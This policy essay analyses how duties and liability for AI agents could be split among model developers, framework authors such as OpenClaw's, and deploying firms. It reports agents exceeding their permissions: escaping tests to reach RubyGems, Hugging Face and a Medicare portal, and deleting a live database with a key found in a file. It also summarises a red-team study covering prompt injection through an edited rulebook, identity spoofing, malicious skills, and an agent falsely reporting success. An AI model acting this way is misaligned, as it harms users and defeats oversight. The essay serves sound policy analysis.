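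Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that breaks into a real company during testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who notes that the Act is a product law whose duties depend on placing something on the market. A model still in testing may not be on the market. The Commission answers that the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. That reading is better if the aim is to prevent accidents, but it leaves open whether the power to withdraw a product from the market helps when the model was never placed there.

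Reporting has also been a weak point. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Regulators can hardly count on prompt reports after 2027 from thousands of small integrators with fewer resources than OpenAI.

The Commission has drafted procedural rules that would give it more time to build cases. Rijo (2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*) reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a total of ten years. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations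 could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

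## Dividing duties among developers, framework authors and deployers

The EU AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk agent to the company that sells it. Lawmakers elsewhere could divide the duties differently, and might start by asking who could best have prevented a particular accident.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to keep its files in order. A large developer trained the model, and a small software company publishes the agent framework, which the firm installed without changes. One night the firm's disk fills up, and the agent deletes a client's records to make room. Nobody has a copy, and rebuilding the records costs $100,000. If the chance of such an accident is 2% a year, the expected loss is:

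```
2% × $100,000 = $2,000 a year
```

The developer could prevent this by spending $10,000 a year to train the model to avoid destructive commands and test that it does. The framework could keep deleted files for 30 days by default, at a storage cost of $50 a year per firm. The bookkeeping firm could spend $500 a year on a restricted login and regular backups. For now, we assume that each precaution works perfectly and that no other firm uses the agent.

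### Four tests for placing a duty

One test is who controls the act. The firm chose the task, supplied the login and could have switched the agent off, so it had more control than anyone else. But it never chose to delete these records. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the user leaves to the agent. In this case, the firm controlled only the goal and the agent's access to its files.

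Another test is who knows about the risk. The developer may have seen the model delete files during testing, and the firm knows that it has no backups, but perhaps neither knows both. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users may not hear about a risk: suppliers keep information confidential, they may not know about a risk they created, and the risk may appear only when somebody combines their products.

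A lawmaker could also ask who can prevent the harm most cheaply. American lawyers use the Hand formula, named after the judge who set it out in 1947. Under this formula, a careful person takes any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The $10,000 of extra training fails this test, while the $50 default and the firm's $500 precaution both pass, and the default costs the least.

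Finally, the developer may be the only one of the three that could easily pay $100,000. That matters a great deal to a client who wants compensation, but it is a poor reason to make the developer responsible for precautions, since being rich doesn't make a company better at preventing accidents.

| Test | Best candidate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the act | Bookkeeping firm | It did not choose the deletion |
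| Knows the risk | Developer and firm, in part | Each may lack the other's information |
| Prevents harm most cheaply | Framework author | The firm can change the default |
| Can pay | Developer | It may have done nothing wrong |

The tests give different answers, but a law can assign the duty to prevent the accident and the duty to pay for it to different parties. It could require the publisher to make the framework keep deleted files by default, and still let the client recover the loss from the firm. The client knows who the firm is and may never have heard of the other two companies.

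### Changing the facts

The ranking changes if many firms use the same model. The developer's $10,000 precaution protects all of them, while the total cost of the other precautions rises with each additional firm.

| Firms using the agent | Expected yearly loss | Model training | Framework default | Precautions by every firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $50 | $500 |
| 20 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
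| 200 | $400,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $10,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |

With more than 200 firms, training the model becomes the cheapest option. A popular model has far more users than that, which is a serious argument for putting duties on developers. But training makes a bad action less likely without ruling it out. If it prevents only half of the accidents, 10,000 firms still lose a total of $10 million a year. The framework default is then well worth another $500,000, and a sensible law would require both the training and the default.

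The firm's duty is the first to end as the possible loss shrinks. If the records cost only $20,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is $400 a year, which does not justify spending $500 but still justifies the $50 default.

Suppose instead that the firm turns off the default to save disk space. It now has control, knows what it has done, and can fix the problem for $50, so the duty to prevent the accident moves to the firm. This would be unfair if the publisher had labelled the setting so badly that nobody could tell what it did.

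If a developer's testers discover that a new version of its model tends to delete files when a disk is full, the developer should have a duty to warn its customers, even if the firm using the model remains responsible for acting on the warning. Retraining the model may cost $10,000, but warning every customer might cost $200.

A firm that can't pay full damages can also have less reason to prevent harm. A firm with only $20,000 cannot lose more than that in a lawsuit, so its expected loss is $400 a year and it saves money by skipping the $500 precaution. The same is true of any firm with less than $25,000. A lawmaker could require such firms to buy insurance, or could rely more on the framework's default.

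A real accident this spring also involved a company outside the three parties in the invented example. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a login problem while working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a key to PocketOS's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the live database. PocketOS could have kept the key somewhere safer, Cursor could have required approval before the deletion, and the cloud company could have delayed it.

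### Regulating upstream or downstream

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung call the company that trains a model the "upstream developer" and anyone who modifies it a "downstream developer". Adding a scaffold counts as a modification, so many integrators are downstream developers, but a firm that uses a finished product unchanged is not.

Upstream developers are practical to regulate because there are few of them and most have the money and staff to comply. A law could require them to build in safeguards or restrict certain modifications. The main objection is that an upstream developer may ban useful modifications to protect itself from those it cannot foresee. If its safeguards fail, a regulator with powers only over upstream developers also cannot act directly against the person who modified the model. Williams and colleagues accept these problems but still think some upstream duties are necessary.

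Downstream rules would cover the people who make the risky changes. But there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and they may know too little about the model to test it properly. A law could apply only to those whose changes might raise a risk to an unacceptable level, and require them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. The framework publisher in our example would probably be exempt, since losing a set of accounts is not that kind of risk.

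The third option in Williams and colleagues is to issue voluntary guidance for downstream developers and clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to them, without passing new rules. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but guidance is easy to ignore and lawsuits come only after the harm. This approach may be good enough when the harm is deleted records, because the prospect of paying $100,000 may persuade firms to make backups.

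They recommend that governments combine the three options by publishing guidance, including modification risks in any rules for upstream developers, and adding narrow downstream rules if the upstream ones prove insufficient. This seems right for severe risks, but it leaves the $50 default to guidance and the courts.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies and relying less on rules triggered by particular models or uses. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

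They mainly argue that a model's training compute has become a poor guide to its danger. A bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by "thinking" for longer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many leading models at coding and maths, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Scaffolds and the computing power used to run a model add risk that a training threshold does not measure.

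Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it uses to generate artificial training data, or count work twice when a training run fails and has to restart. A developer near the limit would have reason to choose whichever answer kept it below. Annual spending is easier to check, although it can be disputed too.

One obvious objection is that a small group with downloaded weights and a good scaffold can be dangerous, but may spend almost nothing on research and so fall outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the new risks they want to address come from systems that cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and that only five to ten American companies build such systems. They do not want company-level rules to replace all others, and many harmful uses of AI are already illegal.

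Their approach works best for matters inside a large developer, such as protecting trade secrets or stopping staff from sabotaging safety systems. It would do little for the bookkeeping firm's client unless a large developer also published the framework.

### Regulating only use

People who would regulate only use argue that developers need freedom to experiment, and that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. Burgess's theory, in which whoever acts on an output is responsible for the act, supports a similar conclusion. Deployers also know things that developers and framework authors cannot, such as whether a file is a client's only copy.

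Cost is a strong objection to this view. If 10,000 firms each spend $500, they spend $5 million in total on a problem that a $500,000 set of defaults could solve. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can also burden developers, because customers who face high compliance costs may not buy AI products.

Making deployers liable could lead them to demand safer frameworks, so that publishers improve their defaults without a law requiring it. This is plausible for a bank with a purchasing department, but less so for a bookkeeping firm that accepts terms it hasn't read. Burgess argues that such terms make the user responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs, but concedes that courts will more often have to divide the blame than find a single culprit.

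Guidance for organisations that use agents applies the same approach more modestly. According to Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, a law firm's summary, organisations should give agents as little access as possible, introduce them in stages, monitor them closely, and require a person to approve high-risk actions. These measures are mostly versions of the $500 precaution, and they make sense regardless of who else has duties.

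### Who would pay under existing law?

The client would probably first sue the bookkeeping firm for breach of contract or negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Nobody could have foreseen the exact command the agent would run that night, and Reed and colleagues discuss the worry that many AI errors are unforeseeable in this sense. But the firm could easily have foreseen that software with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. A court that considers the risk in these general terms would probably find the firm careless for having no backups.

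In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) agrees that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't help a court divide the blame among several companies. California's AB 316 at least prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

**Product liability** lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness, if the product was defective. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, explains that the EU's revised directive treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer too. But the directive covers lost data only if the victim did not use it for work,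 so the client would get nothing for its business records. A family whose agent deleted its holiday photos would have a better claim. (Volunteer programmers raise a separate problem.)

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, offers two comparisons. An employer is usually liable for harm that an employee causes at work, but someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is usually not liable for harm caused by the contractor's careless methods.

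Yao prefers the contractor comparison for a user who gives an agent a broad goal. In one of the paper's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it, so Yao would look first at whoever built an agent that could make such commitments without spending limits or confirmation. If the man had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

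To apply this, a judge would check the agent's log to see whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. In the bookkeeping case, the judge would see that the agent deleted the records to free up space, which was part of keeping the files in order. If the agent had deleted them while drafting a letter, for no reason related to the letter, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for his own purposes. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

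*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This applies even if another company designed the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance concerns consumers, so it would not cover a business client.

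The employee comparison is better for the injured client. The client could sue a careless contractor, but an agent has no money, and the client may not know who built it. Yao's analysis is more useful later, when the bookkeeping firm tries to recover some of the $100,000 from its suppliers.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers of agents, with four parts:

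- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- The company that controls the logging keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

If a log is missing, a court could infer that it would have counted against the company that should have kept it. This rule is valuable because the company with the most reason to hide evidence often controls it.

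The proposal would make the framework's publisher or the developer consider legal as well as technical consequences. Yao notes that Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some commands, but those settings are based on technical risk. A technically ordinary command can still destroy the only copy of a client's accounts. Users could relax the checks but would then bear more of the blame, although Yao would not let a general waiver excuse every serious act.

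The main difficulty is that "high-risk" is broad. If every action that affects an outsider needs confirmation, the agent that sent the café its reminder would have had to ask first. Yao answers that the checks should be proportionate, which leaves courts to decide in each case how many were enough.

### What British and American regulators expect

British regulators have chosen to apply the laws they already have. On 30 October 2026, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* through the DRCF, the forum in which they cooperate. It covers how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and what each regulator is doing. In a letter to ministers in November, the DRCF set out what the regulators expect of companies that bring these agents to market.

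Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. The same day, the CMA (2026) stated that consumer law applies to it, so Meta must describe it clearly, include all important information and offer fair terms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms together. These regulators can therefore deal with both a developer that sells its own agent and a shop that uses somebody else's. But each can enforce rules only within its own field, and a business that loses its records may not fall clearly within any of those fields.

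Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave a simpler answer at a Reuters event on 25 September. He compared agents to tools and objected to talk of systems that "break loose". When a tool does what somebody tells it to do, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Hennis, Ferguson added that when companies described systems as beyond human control, the audit trails later showed that the systems had been carrying out instructions.

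This puts responsibility on whoever gave the instruction, which may be a developer or a deployer, and is consistent with Ferguson's earlier views. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because its maker was not itself writing fake reviews.

The comparison with tools works less well when nobody asked for the harmful act. The bookkeeping firm told its agent to keep the files in order, and PocketOS's agent found the storage key on its own. "Following instructions" only loosely describes what either agent did. Ferguson's remarks are not binding, but they give companies a good reason to record who authorised each task and what permissions they granted.

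### When the developer is also the deployer

Dividing duties is much easier when one company has every role. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a health research task entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI had trained the model and was running it for its own research. The company controlled the agent, knew the most about it, could have restricted its internet access, and could afford to pay. All four tests point to OpenAI, though better security at the portal might also have helped.

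The harder problem was that the government found out late. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay in disclosure.

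Deciding whether the developer or the deployer was responsible would not have prevented that delay, but a duty to report incidents within a few days might have. Hennis notes Ferguson's suggestion that the FTC's power over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers. The case also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of regulating the whole company, because such rules would cover a research model that no customer had bought.

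OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, and the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over safety controls and agents that escaped their test environments. Laws against hacking may be less useful. Zweifel-Keegan cites Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm warned that the main US hacking law requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. A company whose agent breaks in unexpectedly may have been careless without intending the break-in.

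### Duties that fall only on developers

The most prominent recent American plans focus on developers. Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

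Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

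All of these duties would fall on developers. A framework author or a bookkeeping firm cannot delay a training run and does not need an on-site evaluator. The plans might have made the Medicare breach less likely or led to its discovery sooner, but they would not require anyone to keep a copy of the client's records.

The accord's commitments are voluntary, although Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could act against a company that breaks them. But Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to step in (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

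## Whether open-source agent frameworks can be regulated

The bookkeeping firm's client would still have its records if the agent framework had kept deleted files for 30 days. A law could require frameworks to do this by default, but many are open source, meaning the author publishes the code and lets anyone copy, change and share it. The author may be a volunteer with no company, customers or list of users.

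### OpenClaw

In November 2025, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw, a hobby project he wrote largely by prompting an AI model. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to a model of the user's choice, and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that people made more than 11,500 forks (copies that others can develop separately) in about a week.

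OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 and promised to keep supporting OpenClaw (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). An American non-profit foundation, which OpenClaw calls a "neutral steward", now looks after the code. The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the software.

In May, Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, published *Case Study* (2026), which examines the risks. By default, the agent has the same access as the user account that installed it, so it can read any file the user can, including stored keys to other services. Once connected to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. Its logs go to a folder that the computer empties at every restart, so investigators could lose them.

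OpenClaw also runs commands on the user's computer without asking first. Its developers defend this default in OpenClaw's security guide as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The guide assumes one trusted user per installation and offers optional stricter settings. That defence is fair when the user is a programmer who has read the guide, but weaker for the students and senior citizens who were trying the software in China, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenClaw Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI’s Biggest Test Bed*. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* still listed sandboxing as off by default.

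OpenClaw's security record is poor. According to IMDA, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April. More than 100 were rated "high" severity and more than 10 "critical", meaning that a remote attacker with no login could easily take full control. The count is partly due to the number of people looking for vulnerabilities, and the developers had released over 100 updates by then. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and the developers fixed those that needed action.

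Add-ons are a separate problem. OpenClaw users can download "skills", which are files of instructions and code for particular jobs, from a marketplace called ClawHub. IMDA cites scans by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. The marketplace was also growing, so these counts don't show that the share of malicious skills more than doubled. Some were disguised as YouTube downloaders and installed a program that steals data from Macs. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that a skill runs with the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can reach whatever the agent can. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) was still reporting new cases in June.

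An attacker can also plant instructions in the agent's memory. In IMDA's example, one instruction is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but an agent that follows both sends the firm's accounts to a stranger, perhaps weeks after the attacker planted the instructions.

### China's restrictions and subsidies

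In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received internal notices about OpenClaw. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* reports that many told staff not to install it on work computers, while others only required prior approval. Some also covered personal phones on company networks.

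The industry ministry's vulnerability database published advice for users in general, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The advice was to run the latest official version, grant minimal permissions, keep logging on, and avoid copies from third-party sites.

Meanwhile, local governments were trying to attract OpenClaw developers. Shenzhen's Longgang district drafted subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000), and The Online Citizen describes proposed packages in Shenzhen and Wuxi that included free housing and office space. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax launched tools compatible with OpenClaw. Nearly a thousand people reportedly queued at Tencent's headquarters to have engineers install OpenClaw for free. A few days later, sellers on a resale site were charging about 299 yuan ($44) to remove it.

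The central government restricted OpenClaw where a leak would be most damaging, while local officials promoted it as a business opportunity, so these policies are less contradictory than they look. Neither did much to protect ordinary users, such as pensioners, who ran it with the default settings.

### Which failures come from the framework?

A regulator that wants to improve frameworks needs to know which failures a better framework would prevent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from six OpenClaw agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on separate virtual machines, with email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

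The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the planned attack failed. In the failed attacks, for instance, agents refused to forge an email's sender and ignored malicious instructions hidden in an image. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, so their results do not indicate how common those failures are.

Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those that may require a different design. That is a different question from whether the framework or the model was at fault, but their descriptions allow a rough division:

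| What happened | Contribution of the framework or setup | Contribution of the model |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider adopted the owner's display name, opened a new private channel, and got an agent to delete its memory files | Did not enforce a check of the account's permanent ID | Accepted a name and a confident tone as proof |
| An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then handed over the whole email containing it | Gave a stranger access to the owner's mailbox through the agent | Disclosed the number when the request was indirect |
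| Ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each disabled a mail server | No effective storage limit | Did not alert the owner |
| Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days | No limit on rounds or spending | Kept replying |
| An agent reset its email program to hide one message | No tool for deleting a single email, and no approval from the owner | Proposed a drastic fix, then wrongly reported success |

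Most of the failures were caused by both the framework and the model. A framework with identity checks, spending limits and approval steps would have prevented or contained much of the damage, even with the same models. But it would not have fixed a model's failure to recognize that forwarding an email reveals its contents. One failure was caused by neither the framework nor the model. Moonshot's online service for Kimi K2.5 cut off answers about Hong Kong politics with an "unknown error".

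The hardest case to fix began when an outsider persuaded an agent to save a link to a shared rulebook. The outsider later edited the rules, and the agent followed them, trying to shut down other agents and removing people from the chat server. Shapira and colleagues consider this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, a structural weakness because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. A framework cannot reliably prevent these attacks, but it can limit what a hijacked agent can do.

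The study tested only OpenClaw, so it can't show how much the framework contributed to the agents' problems. The researchers also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, and sometimes administrator rights. Chance played a part too. When the same researcher asked the two Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied.

### European law on publishing code

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems that are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or that fall under Article 5, which bans certain uses, or Article 50, which requires transparency. An agent that chats with people may well fall under Article 50, so OpenClaw could lose the exemption. But it is unclear whether a framework counts as an AI system before someone connects it to a model.

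Article 25(4) matters more to the integrator that built the hiring agent on an open-source framework. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the usual written agreement on information and help, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so the framework's author owes the integrator nothing under this article. The integrator can at least read the code, unlike that of a closed product.

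The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, goes further. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, writes that the first report is due within 24 hours and that most of the law's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must sell products with a secure default configuration, and OpenClaw's current defaults would be hard to defend under that rule.

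However, the rule applies to manufacturers, and a volunteer who publishes free code without making money from it is not one. Fermigier adds that the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 confirms that the law doesn't apply to individual contributors or to projects that earn no money.

The law sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. Regulators cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules. The OpenClaw foundation probably qualifies, since companies build products on its code. If so, it would need a process for handling security flaws but could leave the sandbox off.

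The new Product Liability Directive similarly excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The family whose agent deleted their holiday photos would therefore have no claim under the directive against a volunteer author. If a company sold a product containing the same code, the family could claim against the company, even if the volunteer wrote the faulty part.

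### Code as speech in the United States

An American regulator would also have to deal with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The main cases began with encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

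In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley's magazine had posted. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere, because the law targeted what the program did rather than the ideas its code expressed. Such a law can survive a First Amendment challenge if it serves a substantial government interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

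A licence requirement for publishing any agent framework would closely resemble the scheme in *Bernstein*. A rule that a framework must ask before deleting files has a better chance of being upheld under *Corley*, because it concerns what the program does and the author can still publish nearly all of the same code. No court has decided this question for agents, and an author could argue that the government was dictating what to write.

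The US Treasury ran into a different legal limit when it sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from, using programs on a public blockchain that nobody can change or switch off. In November 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned the unchangeable programs, so they were not "property" that it could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

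Prosecutors did, however, charge Roman Storm, one of the service's developers, and the judge rejected his free-speech argument for dismissing the case. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The prosecution relied heavily on what the developers did beyond publishing code, such as running a website for the service and profiting from it. A Dutch court had already convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024.

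Someone who only publishes an agent framework is in a much stronger legal position than Storm. Someone who hosts agents for paying customers is closer to Storm's position, although operating a useful agent is legal, unlike moving criminals' money.

### What an order could achieve

More than 11,500 forks of OpenClaw exist, plus an unknown number of copies on people's computers. If a regulator decided that OpenClaw's defaults were too dangerous, it could send an order to any of five targets.

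Ordering a framework's author to stop publishing it would leave existing copies in circulation and end the official security updates. Users would have to live with old vulnerabilities or trust whichever fork looked best maintained. Ordering the author to change the default settings makes more sense, because new users tend to download the official version and existing users install its updates, though forks could keep the old settings. Such an order would be easier to justify against a foundation with funding and paid staff than against a hobbyist.

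A **code host** such as GitHub can make the software harder to find by removing the main copy and the forks on its own site, but it cannot delete copies on people's computers or on other sites. GitHub took down the Tornado Cash code after the sanctions, then restored it when the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish it. A takedown could also send people to the unofficial copies that China's vulnerability database warned against, and anyone can add malware to those.

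ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons called skills, can remove a malicious skill before more people install it. A regulator could also require it to verify publishers, warn people who have already downloaded a bad skill, and check new skills before releasing them. ClawHub already does some of this. Manifold Security disclosed on 17 June that 23 of 1,508 skills were falsely using official-looking names, and ClawHub removed them within two days, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. ClawHub also scans skills, but its *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026) notes that the scanner doesn't run them, so it may miss code that turns harmful only in use. Users can still install skills from elsewhere, but criminals need a place where many people will find their malicious skills, such as fake YouTube downloaders.

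Orders work best against companies that sell hosted versions. A company that runs OpenClaw on its own servers can change the settings for every customer in an afternoon, keep the logs, and switch off an agent that is causing harm. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which adds limits on files and network access to OpenClaw, shows that stricter defaults are practical. *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that an operator must approve connections to sites outside a default list. In the EU, though, the Cyber Resilience Act generally excludes web services, except for remote processing that a product needs to function. A company that sells OpenClaw as a download will therefore have to meet the secure-default rule, while one that offers it only online may not have to.

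An institution such as a bank controls its own computers, so it can block OpenClaw, search for existing installations, and remove them, however many copies exist elsewhere. China's notices were therefore practical, whatever their other faults. Institutions can also allow limited use. IMDA advises them to run OpenClaw on a separate machine and give it its own accounts. It also advises them to enforce approvals through the system, because an instruction telling the agent to ask first may be "forgotten". These measures do not cover people who run OpenClaw at home.

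Companies that sell access to models can also restrict which frameworks their customers connect, as Anthropic has done with OpenClaw.

### Is the loop too simple to ban?

The most obvious objection to regulating frameworks is that an agent needs very little code. A competent programmer could rewrite the 100-line loop at the core of mini-SWE-agent from memory. A ban on such loops would be hard to word without also covering chatbots, and it might be unconstitutional in the United States.

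This argument is convincing against banning the loop, but much less so against regulating OpenClaw. The people who queued outside Tencent wanted an assistant that already worked with their chat apps, remembered what they told it, and had thousands of add-ons, not just 100 lines of Python. Organisations have to build and maintain those things, and they can comply with rules.

Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. If, hypothetically, 100,000 people install a framework and 10% change the sandbox setting, the sandbox would protect 10,000 people if it were off by default and 90,000 if it were on. People probably have more reason to switch off a restriction that annoys them than to switch one on. But even if half of them turned the sandbox off, 50,000 would still have the protection.

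Safer defaults make an agent less useful when they stop it from seeing the user's files, and tiresome when they make it ask about every command. IMDA accepts that users must trade safety against usefulness, but wants the choice to be "an intentional decision, and not the result of default configurations that were overlooked". A duty to ship agent frameworks with the sandbox on would achieve this, since users could still turn it off but would do so knowingly.

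It makes sense to place this duty on companies that sell agents and on well-funded foundations, and to require marketplaces to check add-ons and warn users about bad ones. Volunteers should probably get guidance instead, because they have little money to pay a fine and many would stop publishing fixes if the duty applied to them.

These rules would mainly protect careless users and the people whose emails their agents can read. They would barely hinder a criminal who wants an agent without restrictions, because he could turn off a sandbox in a minute or write a new agent loop in an evening. To hinder him, a law has to control something that is harder to make, such as a powerful model, or harder to get, such as a bank account.

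## How other laws treat conversion parts and kits

Anyone can lawfully download a published model and an agent framework. Lawmakers who restrict some kinds of agent will have to deal with people who connect the two at home. Other areas of law already cover lawful products that become restricted, or need new approval, once somebody adds a part. Some of these laws restrict the part. Others treat an unfinished kit as the finished product, restrict products that are too easy to convert, or put duties on whoever completes the assembly.

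The leading American cases concern guns, which are far more dangerous than an agent that sends payment reminders. The cases are useful here because their legal tests show how much can depend on a few words.

### Restricting the part

US federal law has tightly controlled machine guns since 1934. It defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". The statute, published on the government site govinfo, also covers "any part designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun, and combinations of parts designed for that purpose. *National Firearms Act Definitions*, from the federal firearms agency ATF, also lists any set of parts that would make a machine gun, if one person has them all.

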